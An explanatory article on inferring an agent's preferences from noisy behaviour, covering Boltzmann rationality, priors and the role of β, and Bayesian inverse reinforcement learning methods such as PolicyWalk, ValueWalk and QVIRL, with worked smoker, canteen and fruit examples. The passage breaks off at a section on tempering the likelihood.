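# Inferring an agent's preferences from imperfect behaviour: priors, noisy rationality and the weight of evidence

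## What is being inferred, and the ideas it takes

Preference inference is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does, when the agent does not always do what serves it best. Economists, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers all work on it. They mostly use the same piece of mathematics but disagree about what it means.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets the cigarettes. An observer who assumes that people always choose what they prefer will wrongly conclude that this person prefers to smoke. But if the observer can call any choice a mistake, the smoking reveals nothing, because it fits a person who loves smoking, hates it or doesn't care. To learn anything, the observer needs some account of how often the agent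 errs, and in what way.

Economists call the direct reading revealed preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes its promise as learning from choices both what a person prefers and how strongly, with the strength expressed as a number. Several theorems support expressing preferences as numbers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, for instance, showed that any preferences obeying a few consistency axioms can be represented by a utility function whose expected value the person maximises. But these theorems take preferences as given, and an observer has to infer them from choices. That requires the further assumption that the agent chooses what it prefers, which the smoker violates.

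Predicting whether a daily smoker will smoke tomorrow doesn't require knowing their preferences, because "smokes every day" is enough. Evans and colleagues point out that a model can predict well and still miss what the person values. Knowing preferences becomes useful when circumstances change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it, so past data contain almost no evidence of what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred Danish car buyers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then simulated other taxes. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon emissions.

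### Rewards, policies and action values

A reward function gives each outcome a number that represents how much the agent prefers it. Economists call this "utility". Suppose the smoker who wants to quit puts the pleasure of a cigarette at 2 and the harm to health at −3.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. One smoker's policy might be to light up with probability 0.9 at a party and 0.3 at home. An observer can see at least samples of the policy, but not the reward function behind it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the field as the attempt to infer the reward function from the policy.

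The action value, written Q, lies between the two. It is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action now and acts optimally afterwards. If tonight's cigarette changes nothing about later evenings, its action value for the would-be quitter is 2 − 3 = −1, compared with 0 for going without. The action value therefore favours not smoking, despite the immediate pleasure. Arora and Doshi's main example, a driver merging into a congested motorway, has the same structure over a few seconds. Braking loses a little speed now but gains a safe gap later, and the action value of braking includes both.

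### The noisy-rationality rule

An agent that always took the action with the highest Q would be easy to read, and a single slip would refute the whole model. The standard repair is to make better actions more likely without making them certain:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × Q(action))

To turn this into probabilities, compute exp(βQ) for every available action and divide each result by the total. The rule goes by several names: noisy rationality, Boltzmann rationality, softmax, and logit in economics. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. For two options the rule reduces to P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in Q)), and when the difference is 1 it gives these figures:

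| β | P(better option) | Odds, better to worse | Average value lost per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 148 to 1 | 0.007 |

At β = 0 the agent tosses a coin, and as β grows without limit it becomes a perfect chooser.

The agent errs less often when more reward is at stake. At β = 1, it errs 27% of the time when 1 unit is at stake and about 5% of the time when 3 units are. Only differences in Q affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to the value of every option changes nothing. β has meaning only relative to the units of reward, since doubling every value and halving β leaves the behaviour unchanged. For this reason Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls any claim about the right β vacuous until the reward scale is fixed.

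### Turning choices into beliefs

The rule predicts behaviour from preferences, and Bayes' rule lets us use it to infer preferences from behaviour. One hypothesis is that the smoker is contented and gains 1, on balance, from each cigarette. Another is that the smoker is a would-be quitter and loses 1.

The prior is the probability an observer gives each hypothesis before seeing any behaviour. Say the person has talked convincingly about wanting to stop, so the observer gives the contented smoker only 1 chance in 10, or odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood is the probability of the observed behaviour if a hypothesis is true. At β = 1 a contented smoker lights up on a given evening with probability 0.73, and a would-be quitter with probability 0.27. The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis once the behaviour has come in, and in odds form the calculation is one multiplication:

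posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of likelihoods

Observing one cigarette changes the odds that this is a contented smoker from 1/9 to (1/9) × (0.73/0.27) = 0.30, so the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.23. That seems a sensible response to weak evidence.

If the person smokes seven evenings in a row and the observer counts each evening as separate evidence, the likelihood ratio of 2.72 is raised to the seventh power, which is about 1,100. The posterior odds are then 122 to 1, and the observer is more than 99% sure that the person is content to smoke. But the rule wrongly treats every lapse as an independent slip. A quitter who slipped that way would smoke all seven evenings in only about one week out of 10,000, whereas a real quitter's lapses have a common cause that returns every evening. This is a systematic error, a mistake that recurs in the same direction, and the noisy-rationality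 rule doesn't account for it. Evans and colleagues warn that an agent who keeps failing to choose a preferred option because of a bias will look like an agent who doesn't prefer it. Their remedy is to include models of temptation among the hypotheses.

### Where the rule comes from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce arrived at the rule in 1959 from an axiom now known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the odds between two options not depend on what else is on offer. Pitis shows that the rule must be exponential if those odds are also an increasing function ψ(d) of only the difference d between the two options' values. With three options a, b and c, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c. So ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ is the difference in value between a and b, and d₂ the difference between b and c. The only increasing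 functions that satisfy this are exponentials, exp(βd). With just two options the argument fails, and any increasing function of the difference would do.

The axiom is also the rule's weak point. If someone values a cigarette and a piece of nicotine gum equally, the rule gives each a probability of one half. If a second, identical cigarette is added, the probability of smoking rises to two thirds. *LESS is More* (2020), a paper on predicting human movement for robots, calls this the duplicates problem. It looks for a better model for trajectories, the sequences of actions that make up a movement, because many of them can be near-copies of one another. A common fix, McFadden's nested logit model, sorts similar options into groups and applies a version of the rule first between groups and then within them. With or without this fix, the observer has to assume which options the agent had, and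 that assumption affects the inferred preferences.

Daniel McFadden brought Luce's rule into economics in the 1970s. Economists had previously described a representative consumer and attributed any departure from the theory to errors in the data, as McFadden (2000) recalled in a Nobel lecture. McFadden made this variation part of the theory. In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden credits the psychologists Thurstone and Luce and the economist Marschak. In McFadden's random-utility model, each person's utility for an option has a part the analyst can predict and a part the analyst cannot see, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the unseen parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities follow Luce's rule exactly. John Rust extended the model from single choices to sequences of choices in 1987.

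In cognitive science the rule became a theory of how people understand one another. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns and runs back the other way. She may be erratic, may have changed her mind, or may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. Inverse planning means computing how an agent with each possible goal would probably act, then applying Bayes' rule to what the agent did. If the hypotheses include only a single fixed goal, a low β is the only explanation for her turn. Allowing goals to change or have stages makes better explanations available. In the first experiment, 16 people watched dots move through mazes and rated where each dot was heading. The model that best fitted these ratings let goals change along the way, with β at 2. So the participants did not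 attribute every odd movement to noise, and an analyst probably shouldn't either.

Machine-learning researchers had a different reason to study the problem. They wanted a reward function to train machines with, but nobody could write one down by hand for a task like driving well. Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 to recover a reward function from demonstrations. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir gave it a Bayesian form, with a prior over reward functions and the noisy-rationality rule as the likelihood.

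### Hidden tastes or mistakes

These fields use the same formula but interpret its noise differently. According to *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000), psychologists such as Luce treat individual choice as random in itself, while McFadden treats it as deterministic and uses randomness to represent what the analyst doesn't know.

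The economists' reading suits their data and their questions. They usually observe many people, once or a few times each, and want to know what share will take the bus. Two commuters who look the same in the data will often choose differently, and a theory of perfect choice has to explain why. Rawat and Rust describe the usual answer, which is to add to each option a shock that the commuter sees but the analyst doesn't. On this reading, a commuter who normally prefers the train but takes the bus because a friend is on it has not made a mistake.

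Researchers who study one agent at a time, on a task with better and worse answers, find it more natural to treat the noise as error. A chess player who leaves the queen undefended, for example, is making a mistake rather than expressing a taste. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies this reading with bounded rationality, the idea that people settle for good enough. If we fix how far a person's choices may fall short of the best option on average, and assume nothing else about how the person chooses, the resulting distribution is the noisy-rationality rule. A larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β.

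For a single choice the two readings fit the data equally well, but they imply different values for how well the agent does. Take options worth 1 and 0, with β = 1. If the noise is error, the agent gets 0.73 on average, less than the 1 it would get by always taking the better option. If the noise is hidden taste, the agent takes the option worth 0 only when its taste makes that option better, and the formula that Rawat and Rust derive puts the average at ln(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.31. In a sequence of choices this difference affects the inference, because the value of an action now depends on how well the agent will choose later. Ramachandran and Amir compute Q as if later choices will be optimal, which is the definition given above and fits the error reading. Rust's models include the future shocks in the value of an action. The two methods can therefore infer different rewards from the same behaviour.

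Neither reading accounts for the smoker's behaviour, because one treats every craving as a preference that the cigarette satisfies and the other treats it as an independent error.

### What the analyst has to decide

The smoker calculation took a few lines and rested on several decisions, none of which the data could make:

- The prior. Odds of 1 to 9 came from taking the person's word. An observer who started at even odds would have reached 0.73 after one cigarette instead of 0.23.
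- The noise level. At β = 5 a single cigarette multiplies the odds by 148, and the same sceptical observer is 94% sure after one evening. At β = 0 no amount of smoking would move the odds at all.
- The model of mistakes. Independent slips made seven evenings look like overwhelming evidence. A craving that returns every evening makes them little more informative than one.
- The checks. An analyst can vary each of these assumptions and see whether the conclusion survives, or test the model on new choices. The smoker shows why good predictions can't be the only test.

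## Computing the posterior from observed choices

The smoker calculation compared two hypotheses about choices that had no later consequences. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to an agent that makes a sequence of decisions and could have any reward function. The observer knows which states (situations) the agent can be in, which actions it can take and where each action is likely to lead. The observer also has a record of what the agent did in which state, but does not know the rewards.

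### From single actions to a posterior

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent is trying to maximise its total reward and not, say, trying things out to see what they are like. They also assume that its policy is stationary, meaning that it doesn't change over time or depend on what the agent did earlier. Someone who orders a burger because they had salad yesterday breaks this second assumption.

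For a candidate reward function R, the calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the action value Q of every action in every state, supposing that R is what the agent wants.
2. Use the noisy-rationality rule to turn these values into a probability for each action the agent took.
3. Multiply the probabilities together. With a stationary policy, each choice is independent of the others once the observer has fixed R and β.
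4. Multiply the result by the prior probability of R, then divide by the total of the same product over all candidate reward functions.

In symbols, if the agent took action aᵢ in state sᵢ:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × ∏ᵢ [ exp(β Q(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(sᵢ, b)) ]

The sum is over every action b available in that state. The next state is also partly random, but the probabilities of moving to each state don't depend on what the agent wants, so they cancel in the posterior.

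Ramachandran and Amir define β (they write α) as the observer's degree of confidence in the agent's ability to choose actions of high value. More usually, β is defined as a property of the agent. The difference matters when the observer doesn't know how reliable the agent is. Strictly, such an observer should average over the possible values of β rather than pick a low one. Ramachandran and Amir acknowledge in a footnote that the probabilities depend on the coefficient, but treat it as fixed for simplicity.

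Suppose a canteen offers salads and burgers, and a regular customer values a salad by d more than a burger. At first, the observer thinks d is equally likely to be 2, 0.5 or −1. Over ten lunches, the customer takes 7 salads and 3 burgers. Each lunch has no effect on later ones, so Q is the reward of the meal.

At β = 1 the customer would choose salad with probability 0.88, 0.62 or 0.27 under the three hypotheses. The likelihood of the ten choices is therefore 0.88⁷ × 0.12³ = 0.00070 if d = 2. The same sum gives 0.00195 if d = 0.5 and 0.00004 if d = −1. The priors are equal, so dividing each likelihood by their total gives the posterior. Other values of β give very different answers:

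| β | d = 2 | d = 0.5 | d = −1 | Value of d that would fit best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 4 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | 0.21 |

With the smoker, a higher β only made the observer surer of the same conclusion, but here it changes which hypothesis is most probable. The rule predicts exactly 70% salads when β × d = ln(7/3) = 0.85, so the data constrain only the product of β and d. A customer who chooses erratically must like salad much more than burgers to choose it seven times out of ten. A reliable customer can't like it much more, because at β = 4 and d = 2 they would take a burger only about once in 3,000 lunches. If the observer assumed perfect choice, the seven salads would require d to be at least 0 and the three burgers would require it to be at most 0. Then d would have to be exactly 0, which rules out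 all three hypotheses.

### The normalising term

The sum in the denominator is the normalising term, and it depends on the reward function R, because R determines the value of the actions the agent passed over as well as the one it took. Ramachandran and Amir write a normalising term for each action, but then merge these terms into one constant and ignore it in their sampling method and proofs. This leaves a score, exp(β × the summed Q of the chosen actions).

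This score can rise without any change in the agent's behaviour. Suppose the task never ends and the agent discounts each further step by a factor of 0.9. Adding 1 to the reward of every state then adds 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to every action value. This leaves the agent's choices unchanged but, at β = 1, multiplies the score for a single observation by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the prior is uniform over a bounded range, the reward function that gives every state the maximum reward scores at least as high as any other, even though it makes all actions equally good and so can't explain why the agent chose one over another.

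In the canteen example, without the full denominator, the posterior depends on which dish the observer sets at 0, even though the customer and the hypotheses stay the same. If the observer sets the burger's value at 0 and the salad's at d, the score at β = 1 is exp(7d), which leaves out the three burger choices and gives d = 2 more than 99.99% of the posterior. If the observer instead sets the salad at 0 and the burger at −d, the score is exp(−3d), and d = −1 gets 99%. With the full denominator, d = 0.5 gets 73% either way.

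Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, called the exponential term in Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 paper an "ad hoc choice" and probably its weakest point. In their version, a reward function and a value of β together determine a policy through the full softmax, and the policy determines the probability of each action. Later authors mostly write the full softmax too, but some present it as Ramachandran and Amir's own likelihood, so a reader who knows the model only second-hand won't notice the difference. Anyone checking an implementation can add a constant to every reward in a task that never ends and confirm that the likelihood stays the same.

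### Mean, mode or the whole distribution

At β = 1, the most probable value of d in the canteen posterior (the mode) is 0.5. The mean is 0.87, which is not one of the hypotheses. Which to report depends on how the answer will be used. Ramachandran and Amir note the standard result that the posterior mean minimises expected squared error and the median minimises expected absolute error.

Often the observer wants to act on the agent's behalf and so needs a policy with low policy loss, which is how much less reward the policy earns than the best policy would under the true reward function. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward minimises expected policy loss. A fixed policy's value is the sum over states of each state's reward times the expected number of visits to it, with later visits counting for less. This sum is linear in the rewards, so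 averaging the policy's value over the posterior gives the same number as computing it once with the mean reward function. The observer can therefore solve one planning problem instead of thousands.

Suppose a friend is ordering for the canteen customer, and salad now involves a wait that lowers its value to the customer by 0.7. The friend would order a burger if they went by the mode of 0.5, which is less than 0.7, but salad if they went by the mean of 0.87. Salad has a 73% chance of leaving the customer 0.2 worse off than a burger and a 26% chance of leaving them 1.3 better off, and the average gain is 0.17.

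The theorem as printed covers every norm, meaning every standard way of combining the losses from different starting states into one number, but the proof only works when the losses are added. If the observer instead takes the square root of the summed squares, a policy whose mistakes all fall under the same hypothesis can be better, even if its average loss is slightly higher.

Choi and Kim argued for using the posterior mode in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011). Their example is a chain of five states with a reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and nothing in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns straight to the left end. The best policy is always to try to move right, and the observed agent does so. The observer has to estimate the two end rewards, knowing that both lie between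 0 and 1, and has wide priors centred on the true values. The policy that is optimal for the posterior mode matches the agent's, but the one that is optimal for the posterior mean does not, because an agent following it would stay at the left end once there.

The likely reason is that averaging over a wide distribution on a short range pulls both estimates towards the middle, which makes the left end look too good and the right end too poor. This is consistent with the theorem, since staying put does minimise expected loss given that posterior. But the observer overrules an agent who was right, because a vague prior and a few choices leave a lot of weight on reward functions that don't fit the behaviour.

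Choi and Kim compared the posterior mode and mean on simulated grids. With the correct prior, the mode's policy lost less value than the mean's in all four settings where they had results for both. In the most lopsided setting, the mode's policy lost 0.16 and the mean's lost 2.21. With a uniform prior, the mode did better in three of the four. Some of that gap may be due to the sampler rather than the mean itself. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found that the 2007 method's results depended most on its starting point, which it improved only slightly.

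Some older methods can also be understood as finding the posterior mode. Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns the mode under one particular prior, provided that the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. Choi and Kim show the same for several other methods that had not been thought of as Bayesian. However, a posterior can have several separate peaks, and Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean because the tallest peak may not represent the whole distribution well.

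Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the whole posterior to estimate how badly a policy could perform, which neither number measures. They draw many reward functions from the posterior, compute how much the policy would lose under each, and find a level that 95% of the losses stay below, with a margin for sampling error. In a driving simulation, they gave the method one demonstration of safe driving and three policies to rank. One drove safely, one changed lanes at random and one tried to hit other cars. The bounds on the policies' losses were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44 respectively, which is the right order. A simpler bound, which assumed the worst possible reward function however improbable, ranked the safe policy last because it kept to the right-hand lane, while the demonstrator had moved between lanes.

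Reporting the whole distribution seems the better default, because a reader can work out the mean or the mode from it but can't recover the distribution from either.

### Why sampling is slow, and how to speed it up

The canteen example had three hypotheses. With a separate reward for each of 144 states, even ten possible values per reward give 10¹⁴⁴ reward functions, too many to list. Observers therefore draw samples, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the possible reward functions that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. At each step, the algorithm proposes a small change to the current reward function. If the new function has a higher posterior probability, the walk moves there. If not, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old one.

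Taking the ratio of two reward functions' posterior probabilities cancels the total over all reward functions, which nobody could compute. The softmax denominators remain because they differ from one reward function to the next.

Most of the computation goes into the likelihood. Evaluating it requires Q, and computing Q from rewards means finding the best plan from every state, which the algorithm may have to do thousands of times. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) still lists this inner planning as one of the field's two basic difficulties. The other is that real demonstrations often come from several people with different rewards. If the algorithm also sorts the demonstrators into groups, the computation grows with the number of groups as well as the number of demonstrations.

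Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, avoids some of the planning by keeping track of the best policy for the current reward function. While that policy remains the best, Q is a linear function of the rewards and takes little computation to update. After each small change to the rewards, the algorithm checks whether any action now has a higher Q-value than the policy's choice. It plans again only if one does, starting from the old policy, which is usually nearly right.

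They also prove that with a uniform prior the walk needs only about N² steps for N states. The proof requires every reward to be smaller than some constant divided by N. This is a real restriction, although they say it isn't because the observer can scale the rewards back up at the end. β has meaning only relative to the units of reward, so shrinking the rewards while keeping β fixed weakens the evidence. Under the proof's conditions, with about one observation per state, the data can change the relative probability of two reward functions only by a bounded factor, however large the problem gets. The guarantee therefore covers posteriors that remain fairly flat, which are the easy ones to sample.

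In experiments on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir observed agents that were good but not perfect, such as one that had stopped learning early. Their method recovered both the rewards and a good policy more accurately than Ng and Russell's.

ValueWalk, the method of Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverses the direction of the calculation. It proposes action values and works out which rewards they imply:

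R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected Q of the best action in the next state)

Here γ is the discount factor. If an action is worth 5, leads to a state whose best action is worth 4, and γ is 0.9, then the action's immediate reward must be 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. This calculation requires no planning. The algorithm uses the rewards to evaluate the prior and the action values to evaluate the likelihood. The calculation is also smooth enough to have a usable gradient, so the sampler can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which takes long steps towards plausible values instead of small random ones.

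Bajgar and colleagues timed three methods on grids of different sizes. The figures are seconds of computing per effective sample, meaning per sample's worth of independent information:

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with gradient steps | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, gradient steps alone made PolicyWalk 13 times faster, and working from action values gave a further 24-fold speedup. On the smallest grid, Bajgar and colleagues checked that ValueWalk and PolicyWalk produced matching posteriors. The agent there always headed for one corner, where the task ended. The true reward in that corner was 10, but the posterior also included mildly negative values, since an agent may head for the exit because the exit is good or because everywhere else is worse.

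ValueWalk is still slow on bigger problems. Training it on simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, took between 2 and 19 hours, while an earlier method, AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021), took 1 to 5 minutes. AVRIL uses variational inference, which starts with a convenient family of distributions and adjusts the parameters until the result is close to the posterior. But it keeps only a single best estimate of the action values, which makes it overconfident.

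*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas in a method called QVIRL. A neural network outputs a mean and a spread for each action value, along with how the values vary together. This joint variation matters because choices reveal only differences between action values, so the values share any uncertainty about their general level. Training raises the probability of the observed choices and penalises distance from the prior over rewards. To keep the mathematics manageable, QVIRL treats every distribution as Gaussian, although the distribution of the highest of several uncertain action values isn't exactly Gaussian.

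The researchers tested QVIRL, ValueWalk and AVRIL on 100 random grids of 64 states, with five demonstrations of five steps each. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, as they should, compared with 89% for ValueWalk and 52% for AVRIL. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100, the policies based on mean rewards scored 71 for QVIRL, 75 for ValueWalk and −22 for AVRIL. QVIRL is less accurate about unlikely outcomes. When the researchers optimised policies for the worst tenth of the reward functions in the posterior, ValueWalk's policy scored 62 on those cases and QVIRL's scored 50.

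QVIRL can also learn from raw screen images, which no earlier Bayesian method could do. Given 20 demonstrations of each game, it scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders, where a strong non-Bayesian imitation method scored 20.0 and 740. In all these tests QVIRL used the value of β that had generated the demonstrations, but Bajgar and colleagues also tried wrong values on grids and found that slightly underestimating β was safer than overestimating it. Speed is no longer the main obstacle to computing a posterior for moderately complex tasks, but faster computation does not correct a wrong likelihood.

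### Comparisons, corrections and the off switch

People also reveal preferences in ways other than doing a task themselves. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* extends the same likelihood to many of them. For each kind of behaviour, the observer must specify the options the person was choosing from and the course of events each option stands for. The noisy-rationality rule then applies as before, except that the reward of each option's course of events replaces Q.

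A pairwise comparison is easy to model. The person picks one of two robot movements, so there are two options and each stands for itself. In a demonstration, the options are all the movements the person could have made. A correction, such as pushing a robot's arm aside, is harder to model. The options are all the pushes the person could have given, and each stands for the robot's planned movement, smoothly bent to pass through the position where that push would put the arm.

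Switching a robot off can also be treated as a choice between two options. Doing nothing stands for the robot finishing its plan, and switching it off stands for what the robot has done so far, followed by standing still. Suppose a cleaning robot is about to cross a rug and its owner turns it off. If the owner hates wheels on the rug, finishing the plan is worth −2 and stopping is worth 0, so at β = 1 the owner would switch the robot off with probability 0.88. If the owner doesn't care about the rug, finishing is worth 1 and the probability falls to 0.27. Switching the robot off therefore multiplies the odds that the owner cares by 3.3, and the observer can combine this with evidence from comparisons or demonstrations by multiplying again.

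However, the observer often has to guess the set of options, and the paper warns that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. Suppose the canteen also served a soup that the customer values exactly as much as a burger but never chose in those ten lunches. At β = 1, the posterior on d = 2 rises from 0.26 to 0.74, and the posterior on d = 0.5 falls from 0.73 to 0.26. Seven salads are stronger evidence of a strong preference for salad when the customer turned down two alternatives each time. An observer who overlooked the soup would wrongly favour d = 0.5, even with the right data and the right β.

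### Gaussian noise and the probit rule

The exponential rule follows if the noise in each option's value has a Gumbel distribution. Gaussian noise gives a different one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model a person who picks whichever of two options seems better after adding independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to the value of each. The difference between two such noise terms is itself Gaussian, with standard deviation √2 σ, so

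P(first option) = Φ(difference in value / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the probit rule. The rest of the Bayesian calculation stays the same. In the canteen, σ = 1.13 makes the probit rule match β = 1 for options of nearly equal value, and the posterior comes out at 0.21, 0.77 and 0.01 instead of 0.26, 0.73 and 0.01.

Benavoli and colleagues interpret σ as a limit on how finely the person can tell options apart. They point out that some of the noise comes from forcing a choice. In an alternative model, the person can decline to choose when two options differ by less than σ, so the observer learns directly that the person is nearly indifferent instead of seeing a nearly random choice.

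The choice between the two rules matters most for large mistakes. If one option is better by 5 units, a person following the exponential rule at β = 1 picks the worse one about once in 150 times. Under the matching probit rule, they pick it less than once in 1,000 times. A single large mistake is therefore much stronger evidence under the probit rule that the observer has misjudged what the person wants.

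## When the prior outweighs the choices

The rationality coefficient β controls how far each choice can move the posterior away from the prior. In the canteen example, the three hypotheses also differed in how strongly the customer preferred salad, which complicated the effect of β. When there are only two hypotheses and they mirror each other, a simple formula gives the number of choices needed to overturn a prior.

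### Apples and pears

An agent values either apples or pears at 1 and the other fruit at 0. If it prefers apples, the noisy-rationality rule says it picks an apple with probability e^β / (e^β + 1). If it prefers pears, the probability is 1 / (e^β + 1). The denominators are the same, so the likelihood ratio for one apple is e^β. Each apple therefore adds exactly β to the log odds that the agent prefers apples, and each pear subtracts β:

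log posterior odds = log prior odds + β × (apples − pears)

Only the lead matters. Eight apples and five pears are worth the same as three apples and no pears.

If the observer starts at 9 to 1 against apples, a probability of 0.10, the formula gives:

| β | Probability of "apples" after one apple | Lead needed to reach even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 22 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 1 |

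At β = 0.1 the observer has barely moved, and anyone who reads the posterior is mostly reading the prior.

### How fast the evidence builds up

A lead of 22 apples is also harder to reach when β is low, because an unreliable agent often picks the fruit it likes less. Suppose the agent really does prefer apples. Its chance of picking an apple exceeds its chance of picking a pear by (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1), which equals tanh(β/2). The expected evidence per choice is therefore

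β × tanh(β/2), or about β²/2 when β is small

The square appears because β sets both how consistently the agent picks apples and how much weight the observer gives each pick.

Prior odds of 9 to 1 for pears correspond to ln 9 = 2.2 on the log scale. At β = 1, each choice contributes 0.46 on average, so overturning the prior takes about 5 choices. At β = 0.1, each contributes 0.005, and it takes about 440 choices, typically 231 apples and 209 pears. Apples' lead after 440 choices has a standard deviation of about 21, and about half the time the observer would still favour pears. For a 95% chance of reaching even odds, the observer needs about 1,900 choices.

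If the two fruits differ in value by d instead of 1, βd replaces β throughout. The choices of an agent with β = 1 that values its fruits at 0.1 and 0 are as uninformative as those of the agent with β = 0.1 above. Choices between nearly equal options reveal little, even when the agent is fairly reliable. However, getting such a preference wrong does the agent little harm.

Sometimes the observer can choose what to ask. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people teaching a robot what to value as it moved around a grid. Demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback when β was high, as one might expect given that the person chooses from every possible route, but comparisons between two routes were more informative when β was low. Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a toy problem in which many options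 don't help to separate the hypotheses. A noisy demonstrator often picks one of these, whereas the observer can design a comparison that leaves them out.

### The prior as a penalty

Most problems have many unknown reward weights instead of two hypotheses. It then helps to take logs:

log posterior = log likelihood + log prior + constant

Choi and Kim reinterpret older methods as finding a posterior mode. These methods maximise a score with two parts. One part measures how well a reward function fits the behaviour, and it acts as the log likelihood. The other is a regularisation term, which expresses a preference for some reward functions over others and acts as the log prior.

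Suppose each weight w has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The log prior then contains a penalty of w²/(2σ²) for each weight. Because β has meaning only relative to the units of reward, the likelihood depends only on the products u = βw. In terms of u, the penalty is

u² / (2β²σ²)

β and σ now appear only as βσ, so this product alone determines the fitted behaviour. Doubling β has the same effect on it as doubling the width of the prior. Assuming a more rational agent therefore amounts to weaker regularisation. (With a prior over policies instead of rewards, assuming a better agent can strengthen the prior.)

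The canteen customer took 7 salads and 3 burgers. Let d, the extra value of a salad, now be any number, with a Gaussian prior of width σ = 1. The most probable values are:

| β | d from the choices alone | d with the prior | Fitted chance of salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

In the top row, the prior outweighs the choices almost completely, and the fitted model gives salad a probability of about 50% even though the customer chose it 70% of the time. In the bottom row, the prior has almost no effect. The inferred preference, d, is strongest in the middle of the table, because the prior keeps d small at low β and a small d is enough to explain the choices at high β.

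Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL with wrong values of β. With few demonstrations, it did best when β was set below its true value, which means treating the expert as less rational than it was. This is what one would expect if a low β acts as a penalty, because strong regularisation usually helps when data are scarce.

Designers often fix β without discussing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs, the usual model implicitly sets β to 1, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The balance between prior and evidence then depends entirely on the regularisation setting, which an engineer may have chosen for other reasons.

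An accurate estimate of the rewards may come from the prior rather than the behaviour. Choi and Kim gave several methods ten demonstrations of 50 steps each on grids of 576 and 1,024 states. With a uniform prior, the posterior mode was between 4.5 and 18.2 away from the true weights, depending on the grid and the number of weights. With the correct Gaussian prior, the distance was 0.8 to 3.2. Maximum margin planning, an older method that also used the correct prior, came equally close. Yet its policies lost between 8.9 and 16.3 in value, compared with at most 0.9 for the mode with the same prior. The older method had evidently learned little from the behaviour, so its accurate weights probably came from the prior.

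### Raising the likelihood to a power

Statisticians have another way to turn down the evidence, which is easy to confuse with lowering β. They raise the whole likelihood to a power η:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × P(choices | R)^η

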